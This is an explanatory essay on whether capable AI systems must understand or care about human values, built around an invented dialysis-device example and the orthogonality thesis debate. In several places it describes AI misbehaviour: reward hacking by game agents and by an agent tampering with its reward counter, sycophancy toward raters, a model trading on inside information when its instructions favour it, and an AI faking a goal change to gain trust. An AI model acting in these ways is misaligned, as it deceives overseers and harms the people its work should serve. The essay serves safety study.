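# Whether capability and value understanding can separate in highly capable AI systems

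## What would it mean for capability and value understanding to come apart?

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) increasingly give their systems work that has no fixed right answer, such as designing products or choosing research questions. This work is worth doing because it benefits people. Must a system that does it well also understand why the results matter to anyone? If it does, will it act on that understanding? Philosophers and AI researchers have argued about versions of both questions for well over a decade, and the answers bear on how safe very capable systems are likely to be.

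In an invented case, a company tells an AI system to find and develop a valuable new medical device, and gives it a budget, a laboratory and a year. The system chooses a dialysis machine, which cleans the blood of people whose kidneys have failed, and makes it small enough to use at home. The machine sells well. The system could have arrived at this same machine in quite different ways. It may have worked out what dialysis patients need, such as more control over their days, and designed for that. It may have followed sales figures, noticed that small machines were selling, and made a smaller one. Or it may have learned what pleases the people who rate its work and written the proposal they were most likely to score highly.

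The histories matter once conditions change. If clinics buy the machines and earn more from one that makes patients come in for frequent paid visits, a system guided by sales will build that one. A system that aims for high ratings will build whatever impresses its raters, who may never have met a dialysis patient.

### Capability, values and proxies

Here, capability means how well a system achieves results across many tasks, whatever the results are for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, defines it similarly, as the tasks or functions a system can perform and how competently it performs them. Neither definition requires the system's purpose to be worthwhile.

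Other well-known definitions do include a value judgement. The charter of the AI company OpenAI describes artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar have proposed testing whether a system can turn $100,000 into $1,000,000 over several months. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue that all such definitions depend on assumptions about which goals are worthwhile, because the word "intelligence" both describes and evaluates. This seems right, but the value judgement in these definitions belongs to the people who wrote them. A system could make the $1,000,000 without understanding why anyone chose money as the measure. Still, "capable" needs a careful definition, because if it simply meant "good at producing what people value", part of the link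 between capability and values would hold by definition, and no experiment could count against it.

A task is open-ended when success isn't completely specified, so part of the work is deciding what counts as a good result. "Develop a valuable device" is open-ended, unlike "Make this pump a tenth lighter without reducing its flow," because somebody has to decide what "valuable" means.

Values are the standards people use to judge some outcomes or actions better than others. They include moral standards such as fairness, but also comfort, privacy and independence. A patient, a nurse and an insurer may rank these differently.

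A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what people value, such as a price, a rating or a test score. Companies rely on proxies because they are easy to measure and often correlate with what people value. Pursuing a proxy becomes a problem when that correlation fails. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists this under "goal misspecification", where the objective developers specify is an imperfect proxy for their intended goal. The report's glossary also defines sycophancy as the tendency of AI systems to flatter or validate users even when that means giving them inaccurate or harmful information. The system that writes its device proposal to please the raters has a similar fault.

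### Knowledge, understanding and motivation

Value knowledge is the ability to say correctly what people value or would judge right in a given case. Suppose most dialysis patients would accept a slower treatment if they could have it at home. A system that says so when asked has value knowledge, even if it took the answer from a survey and does not know why patients feel that way.

Value understanding adds a grasp of the reasons that is good enough to apply the value to new cases. In *Cognitivism about Moral Judgement*, the philosopher Alison Hills (2015) lists six abilities that this grasp involves for moral questions. Someone who understands why an action is wrong can follow another person's explanation, explain why in their own words, draw the verdict from the reasons, identify the reasons given the verdict, and do those last two things for a similar case. Her example of knowledge without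 understanding is a person whose seriously ill friend asks for help to die. The person asks a trusted priest what to do and accepts the answer. If the priest is right, the person now knows what to do, but doesn't grasp the reasons and could not work out the next case alone.

A device system with value understanding would see that home treatment matters to patients because it gives them control over their day. It could then work out that a patient who lives alone and fears needles may have more control at a clinic, which it could not have learned from a survey average. Some philosophers reply to Hills that understanding is just knowing enough of the reasons, but even on their view, a system that knows only the verdict lacks understanding.

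Understanding is harder to test than knowledge. In *ValueDCG*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023) tried to measure the two separately, as "know why" and "know what". In their test, a language model first judges whether a short text expresses a given value. It then explains why, rewrites the text to express the opposite value, and rebuts a rival reading. Another model scores these explanations, and the test measures the gap between the "know what" and "know why" results. The paper illustrates the distinction with two answers to officials who want advice on expanding a public library. One recommends digital technology and self-service desks, which sounds competent but neglects residents who cannot use the technology. The other offers no workable plan but recognises that all residents should have a say.

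Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a small gap on this measure can mean a model is good at both parts or bad at both. Fluent explanations are also weak evidence on their own. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) uses Haas and colleagues' distinction between moral performance, which is producing acceptable answers, and moral competence, which is producing them for the right reasons. Haas and colleagues warn of a "facsimile problem", in which a model imitates the form of moral reasoning with nothing stable behind it. This is why the definition of value understanding emphasizes new cases. A system can copy a familiar explanation, but it is less likely to find a ready-made answer for the patient who fears needles.

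A system has value motivation when a value moves it to act. Suppose the sales data favour the machine that ties patients to the clinic. Such a system would recommend against that machine because it is worse for patients, and would accept the lower sales.

People seem able to understand values without being motivated by them. Dishaw (2024), in *The Object of Moral Understanding*, imagines a hedge fund manager who plans to buy the rights to a medicine that many people need and raise its price. The manager can explain that this would be wrong because nobody could justify it to the people who could no longer afford the medicine. He does not treat that as a reason to hold back, and he goes ahead. Dishaw thinks this manager's understanding is also defective, since he fails to see how the wrongness of an action bears on what he should do. Dishaw contrasts him with a second manager, whose failing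 is purely one of motivation. The second manager concludes that he should not raise the price, but raises it anyway because the profit is too tempting.

Part of this disagreement is about what the word "understanding" covers. Under the definition above, both managers understand, since both could explain the wrong and recognise it in the next case. Under Dishaw's wider notion, an AI system that could explain patients' interests perfectly but gave them no weight would count as lacking some understanding, though the choice of definition would make the patients no better off.

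### Two separations

Capability can therefore separate from understanding, and understanding can separate from motivation. In the first case, a system does open-ended work well but has no grasp of the values that make the work worth doing, like the system that follows sales figures. In the second, a system understands what dialysis patients need and uses that knowledge to write a persuasive brochure for the wrong machine. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that an agent could in principle have almost any final goal (a goal pursued for its own sake), however intelligent it is. It bears mainly on the second case.

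Evidence about one of these separations does not settle the other. Suppose it were proved that no system could succeed at device development without a detailed picture of what patients value. That would rule out capability without understanding in that line of work, but it would not settle the question of motivation, since a swindler also needs an accurate picture of what the victim cares about. Suppose instead it were proved that understanding a value always brings a motive to act on it. Capable systems might still run on sales figures and never acquire the understanding. Bad conduct is also ambiguous. If the system builds the machine that is worse for patients, an observer can't tell from the machine alone whether the system failed to see the harm or saw it and carried on.

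In 2023 the language model GPT-4 gave sensible answers to ethical questions, and some people concluded that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation known for its warnings about advanced AI, had overestimated the difficulty of making AI safe. Matthew Barnett's essay *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) gives a deliberately rough version of MIRI's reply, which is that the hard part was always getting an AI to care about human values, and GPT-4's answers do not show that it cares. Barnett grants that MIRI never expected AI to lack an understanding of values, and he does not claim that GPT-4 cares about them. He argues that MIRI had also expected it to be hard to get a machine to produce a usable judgement of good and bad outcomes that people can inspect, and that GPT-4 was good evidence that this is easier than MIRI thought.

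Barnett's essay also quotes a 2017 MIRI research agenda with an analogy for understanding without motivation. People who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction do not start to disapprove of contraceptives. The analogy shows that a mind can understand the process that shaped it without being motivated by its "purpose", but not how often this would happen in systems trained on human writing and human approval. That depends partly on how the training works.

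### How developers make a language model

Much of the relevant evidence comes from large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model is a neural network, essentially a very large collection of adjustable numbers called weights. To train it, developers show the network an example, compare its output with the desired one, and adjust the weights slightly to make a better output more likely. They repeat this an enormous number of times, in stages.

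The first stage is pretraining, in which the network learns to predict what comes next in text from across the internet. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this involves billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a "base model", which is good at continuing text but has not yet learned to behave as an assistant. No one marks the opinions in the text as right or wrong, but the text contains a lot of information about values, from ethics papers and advice columns to patients' complaints about their dialysis. Some representation of what bothers patients helps the model predict how such a complaint continues. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025) describes current pretraining as largely "value-agnostic", because it exposes a model to a chaotic blend of perspectives without committing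 it to any. A base model could therefore contain a lot of knowledge about values without having a settled tendency to act on it.

Next, developers usually train the model to imitate examples of good answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. They then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare or score the model's answers and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. The ratings reflect what the raters approve of and can directly shape the model's behavior. But they are a proxy for how good an answer is, and raters can approve of a device proposal that would serve patients badly.

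Developers also train models on tasks that a program can check, such as math problems with known answers or code that must pass a set of tests. This method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, can make a model much more capable, but it seems to add little information about values beyond what the choice of tasks implies. For example, code that passes its tests gets the same reward whether or not anyone needed it.

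In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) studied when the values that models express take shape. They trained four base models and tested saved copies along the way with 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion. Another model classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Supervised fine-tuning had the largest effect, often very early. When one small model was fine-tuned on real chatbot conversations, its average probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38 and came close to its peak after 9% of the training steps. The same base model moved towards supporting immigration when it was fine-tuned on machine-written instructions instead. Later training on standard sets of preferred and rejected answers changed little, because both kinds of answer tended to express the same values. Training on pairs of answers written to express clearly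 opposed values did shift the model's stances.

These measurements concern the positions a model states, which are limited evidence of what it understands and even weaker evidence of what motivates it. Bhatia and colleagues also did not examine pretraining, which other work suggests matters. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) cites a finding by Tice and colleagues that pretraining data about well-behaved AI cut a model's misalignment score from 45% to 9%, although later training weakened the effect. In the paper's own experiments, the researchers instilled compassion for animals in models during a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. Later training for helpfulness eroded that compassion, while training on coding left it largely in place. Models can therefore learn about values at several stages of training, but may not retain what they learn at one stage through the next.

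### Why the answer matters

If capability brought an understanding of values, and that understanding brought the motivation to act on them, more capable systems would be safer without special effort. The device company could buy the most capable system on the market and trust it to look after patients. If capability does not bring understanding, someone has to supply the understanding of what patients need, or keep checking the system's work against those needs. If understanding does not bring motivation, teaching the system more about patients will not be enough, and might make it better at selling them the wrong machine.

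The essay *Alignment will happen by default* discusses a test in which a model could trade on inside information. The rate of misconduct was close to 0% when the instructions strongly discouraged such trading and close to 100% when they strongly encouraged it. The essay treats the misconduct as mostly a misunderstanding about what people wanted, and predicts that greater capability will reduce it. That is plausible for a system that is already trying to do what its users want. But a model that trades illegally almost every time its instructions favour it is showing obedience, which protects others only as long as the person giving the instructions cares about them.

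## What does the orthogonality thesis claim, and what does it leave open?

The orthogonality thesis is the best-known statement of the idea that a very capable system need not have good goals. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", so almost any pairing of the two is possible in principle. A highly intelligent agent could therefore want only to count the grains of sand on a beach, or to make as many paperclips as possible.

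Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". This is an instrumental notion which, like capability, leaves out whether the goals are worth pursuing. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about all his future pain except pain on future Tuesdays, and thought him irrational. Bostrom borrows the example but needs only the weaker point that the man could still be an excellent planner. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) discusses two philosophers who think that arguments about AI risk need a richer notion, "general intelligence". But reserving the word "intelligence" for that richer notion would not make the paperclip maker any less effective.

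The thesis draws partly on the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, an agent could learn any number of facts about what is good without wanting to do any of it. Bostrom thinks his thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. An agent might have other desires strong enough to override any motive that its beliefs produced. It might become very intelligent without forming the beliefs that would motivate it, or its mind might be so alien that it contained nothing like human beliefs and desires.

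Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system may be unable to hold complicated goals, and a mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The 2012 paper calls these constraints "weak". Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* drops that word, as *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014) points out, and also the claim that agents can "freely vary" along the two axes. The same essay argues that the exceptions defeat the thesis, strictly speaking, because countless goals are too complex for a simple agent to hold. This is true, but it matters little for AI safety, where the worry is about highly intelligent agents.

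### Goals and knowledge

The thesis is about an agent's ultimate goals, and it puts no limit on what the agent knows. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung stresses that a superintelligence could say better than anyone what it ought to do, and write excellent ethics papers, without caring about any of it. The reading-group notes *Superintelligence 12* summarise a similar case from *Superintelligence*, in which an AI asked to make people smile manipulates their facial muscles. The AI knows that this is not what the person asking meant, but its goal is to produce smiles.

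Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) make the same point in *Orthogonality*, the current statement of the thesis and part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine a machine that wants to make tiny titanium cubes. Once it was smart enough, they write, it would probably be much better than people at calculating which action is most moral, and it "could ace a written exam on ethics", but it would still choose whichever action produces the most cubes.

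The thesis therefore leaves open whether capability brings an understanding of what people value. An AI that makes paperclips would need to know a lot about people if it had to buy steel, hire staff and reassure inspectors, but it might need to know nothing about them if it worked alone on an asteroid. Both cases are consistent with the thesis, so it is not evidence that a system could do a dialysis company's work well and have no idea what patients value.

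### Could such agents exist?

Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013) gives the most detailed defence of the thesis. Armstrong accepts that the thesis is false if taken literally, and defends a restricted version, which says that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, provided the goal is not unmanageably complex and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence.

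He starts with theoretical agents, above all AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised. AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal reward-seeker. It considers every computer program that could have produced its observations so far and gives a program n bits long a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so shorter programs count more. It uses the weighted programs to predict the results of each course of action, then takes the action with the highest expected total reward. The reward is a number supplied from outside, so replacing a reward for curing diseases with one for making paperclips leaves the rest of the calculation the same.

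Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer could carry out the full calculation. AIXI also shows only that an intelligent agent can pursue any signal, not that it can pursue any goal in the outside world. According to Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an encyclopedia entry by Yudkowsky, even a cut-down version that a computer could run in principle can pursue only direct functions of its sensory data, such as a reward signal. If such an agent gets its reward from a paperclip counter, it tries to maximize the counter's reading, and may tamper with the counter instead of making paperclips.

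Armstrong then turns to agents that could physically exist. Suppose an AIXI-like agent with some goal G sets out to design a machine that could exist in our universe and would achieve G. If it succeeds, such a machine is possible, whoever designs it. Someone who denies the thesis has to say that for some G, even this designer must fail, no training or evolution could produce an efficient agent with goal G, and a rich human society that badly wanted to achieve G could not do so.

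The example of the imaginary designer does not prove much by itself, since whether the designer would succeed is what is in dispute. The example of a human society is more persuasive, because societies exist and pursue all sorts of goals when the incentives are strong enough. A critic could answer that a society working for a reward pursues G only as a means to something else. Armstrong replies by putting the worker and the source of the incentive into one system. One part checks whether G is being achieved and punishes or deletes the other part if it is not. The whole system then behaves as if G were its final goal, although one part cares only about survival.

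For superhuman systems, Armstrong's best argument uses an "Oracle", an AI that only answers questions, and does so accurately. If people could build one, they could connect it to a simpler AI with goal G. The simpler AI would ask what each available action would lead to and choose the one that best served G. In the dialysis company, G might be sales. To predict which machine patients would buy, the Oracle would have to consider what they want, but the combined system would use those predictions only to sell more. This seems a realistic way for a system to understand values without being motivated by them, since it requires only a good predictor and a simpler AI with a poor goal.

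Armstrong thinks his arguments make the thesis more likely to be true of systems that people could build, but he does not think they prove it. He says its relevance for AI designers is "mainly limited to a warning" that intelligence does not guarantee good goals.

### Yudkowsky's weak and strong forms

Yudkowsky's Arbital entry presents the orthogonality thesis as the claim that "there exists at least one possible agent" with a given combination of intelligence and goal. This would be true even if nearly every AI that people could build turned out to be kind.

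One argument for the orthogonality thesis is that the range of possible minds is enormous, so for any goal one can name, some possible mind probably has it. Yudkowsky admits that this is weak on its own, because it would equally support the existence of brilliant minds that believe 2 + 2 = 5. His better argument starts with aliens who credibly offer people a million dollars for every paperclip they make. People would have no special difficulty working out how many paperclips a plan would produce, or searching for plans that would produce more. These are factual questions, and people could answer them without loving paperclips. An agent could therefore exist that answers the same questions equally well and acts on the answers without being paid.

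This leads to what Yudkowsky calls the strong form, which says that an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake needs no extra complexity and has no special handicap. On this view, pursuing a goal is only as hard as working out how to achieve it. Impossible goals, such as making the number of apples on a table both odd and even, don't count against the strong form. But it would be false if, for example, an agent could keep wanting paperclips only by being too unintelligent to notice that they are pointless. It would also be false if agents with strange goals had special trouble staying committed to them or building successors that shared them.

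Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, doubted in the comments on the entry that anyone should be 99% confident of this. He suggested that a powerful agent might contain many internal processes that compete for influence, and that it might need constant effort to keep them working towards one overall goal. An agent with simpler values might need less. Christiano still thought a version of the thesis that tolerated a large loss of efficiency was very likely true. But if the thesis failed, he thought it was much more likely to fail for human values than for a goal like making paperclips. Evidence against the strong form would therefore not necessarily be reassuring, because it might mean that systems with humane goals are at a disadvantage.

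### Training a system on any reward

These arguments are about minds in general, but Dung offers a version for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. A developer can choose more or less any reward function (the rule that assigns the numbers) and train a system to become excellent at maximising it. Dung's evidence includes systems that became very good at the wrong thing, such as video-game systems that found ways to collect points indefinitely by moving in circles instead of playing the game as intended. If the reward function fixes the system's final goal, and its skill at earning reward counts as intelligence, then its intelligence and its final goal are independent.

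One practical limit is that a system that almost never receives a reward has little to learn from. Dung also relies on a thin notion of a goal, as a pattern in what a system does, and he calls these positive reasons tentative in his summary of the paper. The bigger gap, as he points out, is that moving in circles for points is a narrow skill, and it is an open question whether a wide variety of rewards could also produce the ability to handle many complex real-world tasks. If only some rewards could, broad ability would limit a system's goals.

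Current language models don't settle whether training on an arbitrary goal can produce broad abilities. They acquired many of their broad abilities by learning to predict human writing, which is hardly an arbitrary objective. Nobody has shown that a system trained from the start only to make paperclips could learn to negotiate a contract or run a laboratory. It also isn't clear that such a system would fail, since both skills would help it make more paperclips if it had enough freedom to use them.

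A theorem about a much simpler setting shows how one body of knowledge can serve any goal. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that first explores an environment with no reward at all and only later finds out what it should achieve. The environment has S possible states. In each state the agent chooses one of A actions, and each episode lasts H steps. The algorithm works as follows:

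1. It takes each state in turn as a practice target and learns strategies for reaching it.
2. It follows a random mix of these strategies and records what happens.
3. It uses the records to estimate how likely each action is to lead from one state to another.
4. When someone supplies a reward function, it plans from those estimates without any further exploration.

Jin and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the resulting plans score within a chosen margin ε of the best possible. This holds for any number of reward functions, even if an opponent designs them. In the proof, they could ignore states that no strategy is likely to reach, because those states barely affect the score.

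But this neutrality between goals requires more exploration. Leaving aside H and some smaller terms, the number of exploratory episodes grows in proportion to S²A/ε², compared with SA/ε² for an agent that knows its reward in advance. The researchers proved that no algorithm can avoid this extra factor of S, the number of states. With 1,000 states, preparing for any goal could take roughly a thousand times as much exploration in the worst case. A real-world system could never visit every state, so something has to steer what it learns. Heylighen, in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), takes a related idea much further and rejects any complete separation of intelligence from values.

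The theorem also assumes that the list of states is given and never changes. Every reward function assigns numbers to the states on that list. Real agents have to work out for themselves what exists in the world, and they revise their answers as they learn.

### Can a goal stay fixed while concepts change?

Jessica Taylor bases an objection on that revision in *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024). Agents express their goals in terms of what they think exists, and more intelligent agents tend to adopt more realistic pictures of the world. An agent that wants paperclips may later come to describe the world in terms of particles or quantum fields. It then has to decide which arrangements of them count as paperclips, and its old goal may not settle this. Taylor knows of no satisfactory general method for translating a goal from old concepts into new ones. She concludes that goals and intelligence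 are correlated, because both are tied to an agent's concepts, and that Yudkowsky's strong form of the thesis is false.

Taylor also rejects the opposite view, that all agents converge on the same goals as they become more intelligent. She calls the relation between intelligence and values "oblique", meaning that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without determining what they become. In one of her human examples, people who have thought a lot about personal identity are more likely to accept that being made of the same atoms is not what matters. She thinks that more thinking changed their values, and that this change is hard to redescribe as new information applied to an unchanging goal.

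How much a goal changes with new knowledge probably depends on the goal. People who learn that a table is mostly empty space still want tables. Ideas such as independence may be harder to apply to new situations. Suppose a future device could alter a dialysis patient's brain so that she no longer minded three clinic visits a week. It is unclear whether that would make her more independent, because the everyday concept did not develop with such cases in mind. A system built to promote independence would have to extend the concept to cover them, and two equally intelligent systems might do so differently.

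Taylor's argument counts against the strong form more than the weak one. Some combinations of intelligence and goal may be unnatural or rare, but a brilliant agent could still have a terrible goal. The argument also doesn't make safety research unnecessary. In a comment on the essay, the researcher Wei Dai observed that aligning AI with human values seems as important as ever if superintelligences can end up with different values, only some of which match ours.

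### Changing a goal to get a better deal

An agent might also have a reason to change its own goal. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, describe an AI that would benefit if a person called Alice cooperated with it. The AI promises her a reward, but once she has cooperated it will gain nothing by keeping its promise. Alice foresees this and refuses. If the AI could visibly change its goals so that it disliked breaking promises, Alice would trust it and both would be better off. A more intelligent AI might be better at spotting such opportunities, in which case its goals would depend partly on its intelligence.

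Miller and colleagues distinguish a weak and a strong thesis, which they define differently from Yudkowsky. The weak thesis is that more or less any pairing of intelligence and goal can exist in some environment, and the strong thesis is that it can exist in every environment. Their examples count only against the strong thesis, and how much an AI's goal changes depends on the competition it faces. An AI far more powerful than everyone else does not need to bargain and can keep its goal. One with a few powerful rivals would probably adjust its goal somewhat. Among many equally matched AIs struggling to survive, nearly all of the original goal might disappear, and the survivors might end up with almost the same goals.

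The change benefits the AI only if others can see at least part of its goals. This is hard at present because a language model's goals, if it has any, are encoded in billions of weights that nobody can read reliably. An AI would benefit even more from faking the change, if it could. The argument also gives little reason to expect kindness towards people who have nothing to bargain with. For example, a dialysis company's AI might come to value keeping its word to hospital buyers but remain indifferent to patients.

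*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) extends this kind of reasoning to competition in general. The essay grants that a highly intelligent agent devoted to making paperclips is logically possible, but argues that realistic training, self-modification and competition would not plausibly produce one. It predicts that agents that value greater intelligence for its own sake will win, because an agent devoted to paperclips has to keep translating an old concept into new terms while its rivals don't. This prediction is speculative, and the essay concedes that a system with a crude goal might win early and shut out its competitors. So far, developers and customers decide which AI systems survive, and they select for usefulness as well as intelligence.

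### From possible to likely

Many readers have taken the thesis as a claim about probability. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes three claims that people confuse. The first is that intelligent agents with almost any goal are possible. The second is that AI has a substantial chance of being unfriendly. The third and most extreme is that intelligence and goals are almost unrelated, so a friendly AI would be a fluke. The essay argues that Bostrom and Armstrong support only the first, but that their wording makes it easy to move from it to the others.

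In an informal poll for the essay, 14 of 16 people took the thesis to mean that intelligence and goals have at most an extremely weak relationship. In a second poll with different wording, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility. The samples are tiny and the wording clearly affected the answers, but people do seem confused about what the thesis claims.

The thesis's main defenders, Bostrom and Yudkowsky and Soares, do not claim that it shows how easily an AI can be given a particular goal. Bostrom notes in a footnote that it does not imply this would be easy with a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares write that it has no bearing on how easy or hard it is to create an AI with a given objective, and that any training method will favour some preferences over others. On the modest reading in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), which fits the arguments well,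 training a very capable system does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare.

Which goals an AI is likely to have depends on its training, and the same authors disagree about which ones are likely. In 2012, Bostrom thought it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand, than one with human-like values. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that current methods most easily produce preferences that are complex, strange and unintended. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* points out that nearly all developers want their systems to be compatible with human interests, which could produce a strong link between capability and good goals even if nothing about intelligence requires one. The orthogonality thesis could be true even if all of these predictions were wrong.

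When the company chooses a system to design its dialysis machines, the thesis is a reason not to treat a record of brilliant engineering as proof that the system cares about patients. To estimate how likely it is to care, the company would have to look at how the developer trained the system and how the system behaves when sales and patients' interests conflict.

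## Does open-ended economic work require knowing what people value?

The orthogonality thesis leaves open how much a system has to know about people in order to do useful work for them. Some writers think it has to know a great deal. The essay *Alignment Is Capability* (December 2025) puts the case boldly. It holds that a model that scores well on benchmarks but misreads what people intend is simply a less capable model, because nearly every task people give it is full of human values and assumptions. Laid out in steps, the argument is short:

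1. A request for open-ended work leaves most of what the client wants unsaid.
2. Filling that gap takes knowledge of what people value.
3. So a system without that knowledge will do the work badly.

The first premise, that people can't fully specify what they want, is hard to dispute. A company that orders a home dialysis machine is unlikely to write down that a patient should be able to sleep beside it, or that it shouldn't make a bedroom look like a hospital ward. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* makes the same point about ordinary shopping. A buyer cares about price, safety, beauty, reliability, sustainability, bulk and indefinitely many other things. Even with a fixed list of 24 criteria, the buyer couldn't say exactly how to score elegance, or whether sustainability matters three times as much as safety or only one and a half times. People make such trade-offs every day without being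 able to state them in a brief.

The second premise is only partly true, because much of what a client leaves unsaid has little to do with values. Nobody who orders a pump adds that it must not leak, because any competent engineer knows what pumps are for. But suppose an engineer can make a dialysis machine quieter only by making each session an hour longer. The better design depends on whether patients would prefer a quieter machine or a shorter session, and no fact about pumps settles that. Open-ended work involves many choices like this one, and for them the premise looks right, though a good survey might provide all the knowledge required.

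### Can a brilliant system misread "happy"?

In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore (2014) used similar reasoning to criticise stories about superintelligent AI. In one, engineers program an AI to maximise human pleasure, and it puts everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical associated with pleasure. In another, it rewires people's brains so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars. Loosemore thinks these stories contradict themselves because the AI is supposed to be too clever for anyone to stop, yet it believes that benevolence could involve forcing people into something violently against their will. Most people would doubt the sanity of a human who proposed such a plan.

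Loosemore blames a picture of AI in which the system stores its knowledge as statements, reasons from them by logical rules and picks whatever action scores highest. He argues that the stories also depend on a "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", under which nothing can make the AI suspect its own reasoning once it has concluded that the drip is best. In his view, an intelligent system would know that its abstract concepts have unclear boundaries, that its probabilities contain errors and that it often has to cut a search short. When its programmers protested, it would therefore have good grounds to think it had made a mistake. He expects even a badly designed system to notice the contradiction and redesign itself to be safe.

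As an alternative, Loosemore describes "swarm relaxation", in which many small elements, often with no clear meaning of their own, adjust to one another until they satisfy as many loose constraints as possible. He counted the world's roughly seven billion people as working systems of this kind, and found no general-purpose system of the logical kind. Language models are closer to his swarm than to his logical machine, since their knowledge of happiness is spread across billions of weights rather than held in a single definition. A current chatbot asked how to make people happier will probably suggest friendship and sleep, which counts in Loosemore's favour.

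Loosemore's argument works best for a system that receives its goal as a sentence and has to interpret it. An interpretation can be wrong, and a clever system should be good at noticing when it is. The argument is much weaker for a system whose goal comes from a reward. Suppose training has left a system pursuing high dopamine levels for their own sake. It can agree with its programmers that they meant something else without contradicting itself, because its goal is not a belief about what they meant. So Loosemore gives a good reason to expect a highly capable system to have understanding, but not to expect it to redesign itself.

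### Values as a way to narrow the search

Heylighen's case in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* rests on the limits of computation, especially the frame problem. This began as a technical puzzle about how a logical program could represent everything that an action leaves unchanged. Many philosophers and cognitive scientists now use the name for the broader problem of how any mind picks out what is relevant without first checking everything that might be. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and Heylighen takes a game to last about 60 turns. That gives 30⁶⁰, or roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. A 500-word answer, with 10,000 words to choose from at each step, has 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, so no computer could examine them all and choose the best.

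The physical world is worse, because it has no fixed list of moves. A system devoted to paperclips could never finish listing the possible obstacles to its plan, which include termites, rust, sunspots and nesting birds. The remedies also interact. Replacing wooden beams with metal ones keeps out termites but increases the risk of rust.

Organisms cope because evolution has given them values that work as "relevance filters". An animal spits out a bitter berry without working out whether it is poisonous, and its eyes pick out threats and opportunities while mostly ignoring the background. On this account, values determine which few possibilities an agent considers at all, so it doesn't first build a neutral picture of the world and then consult its values. Language models got their filters from people by learning to continue human writing, and so learning what human authors thought worth saying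 at each point. A model asked to plan a paperclip factory will therefore consider machinery and materials, but not the use of human bodies. Heylighen concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models, and that an intelligence cut off from values would face an unmanageable search.

The frame problem shows that a capable system needs shortcuts, but they don't have to be human values. In 2017, the AI company DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess from only the rules and games against itself, and beat one of the strongest chess programs of the time. It handled the vast number of possible move sequences by learning which positions and moves tend to lead to a win. This is a kind of evaluation, but it serves only the goal of winning and doesn't draw on what people care about. Similarly, a device system that pursued sales could learn to attend to insurers' payment rules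 and ignore patients' loneliness except where it affected orders.

A defender of Heylighen could fairly answer that chess has fixed rules and a clear result, and that nobody can practice developing medical devices millions of times. For such open-ended work, ready-made filters from human writing are probably by far the easiest to obtain. This helps explain why the systems that do this work today have learned so much about human values, but showing that a capable system must represent those values takes a formal argument.

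It doesn't explain which values will steer a particular answer. Heylighen assumes that authors mostly write what their readers would find morally acceptable, and concludes that a model is unlikely to produce unethical continuations. But human writing also includes scam emails and villains' speeches, and a model that is good at continuing text must be able to continue those too.

### Applying "cruel" to a new case

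The philosopher John McDowell made a related argument in *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981) about words that both describe and evaluate, such as "cruel" or "kind". He questioned the view, held by some philosophers, that such a word has two separable parts. On this view, "cruel" picks out a kind of behaviour, which anyone could learn to recognise, and adds an expression of disapproval. If that were right, a machine could learn to recognise the behaviour and sort new cases correctly without any idea of why people object to it.

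McDowell doubts that the two parts can always be separated. People might call it cruel to mock a stammer, keep a dog on a short chain or tell a dying man an unwelcome truth he didn't need to hear. A surgeon may cause far more pain without being cruel. Nothing obvious unites the cruel acts except what people see as wrong with them. Someone who had memorised the list but didn't see this would not know how to judge the next case, since a finite set of examples can be continued in many ways. McDowell thinks outsiders must try to make sense of a community's concern before they can use its word, but they don't have to share it. His conclusion therefore supports a link between competent judgement and value understanding, but it doesn't settle whether someone who understands a value will be motivated by it.

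Briefs for open-ended work are full of words like "welcoming" for a bathroom or "dignified" for a medical device, and whoever does the work has to apply them to designs that nobody has made before.

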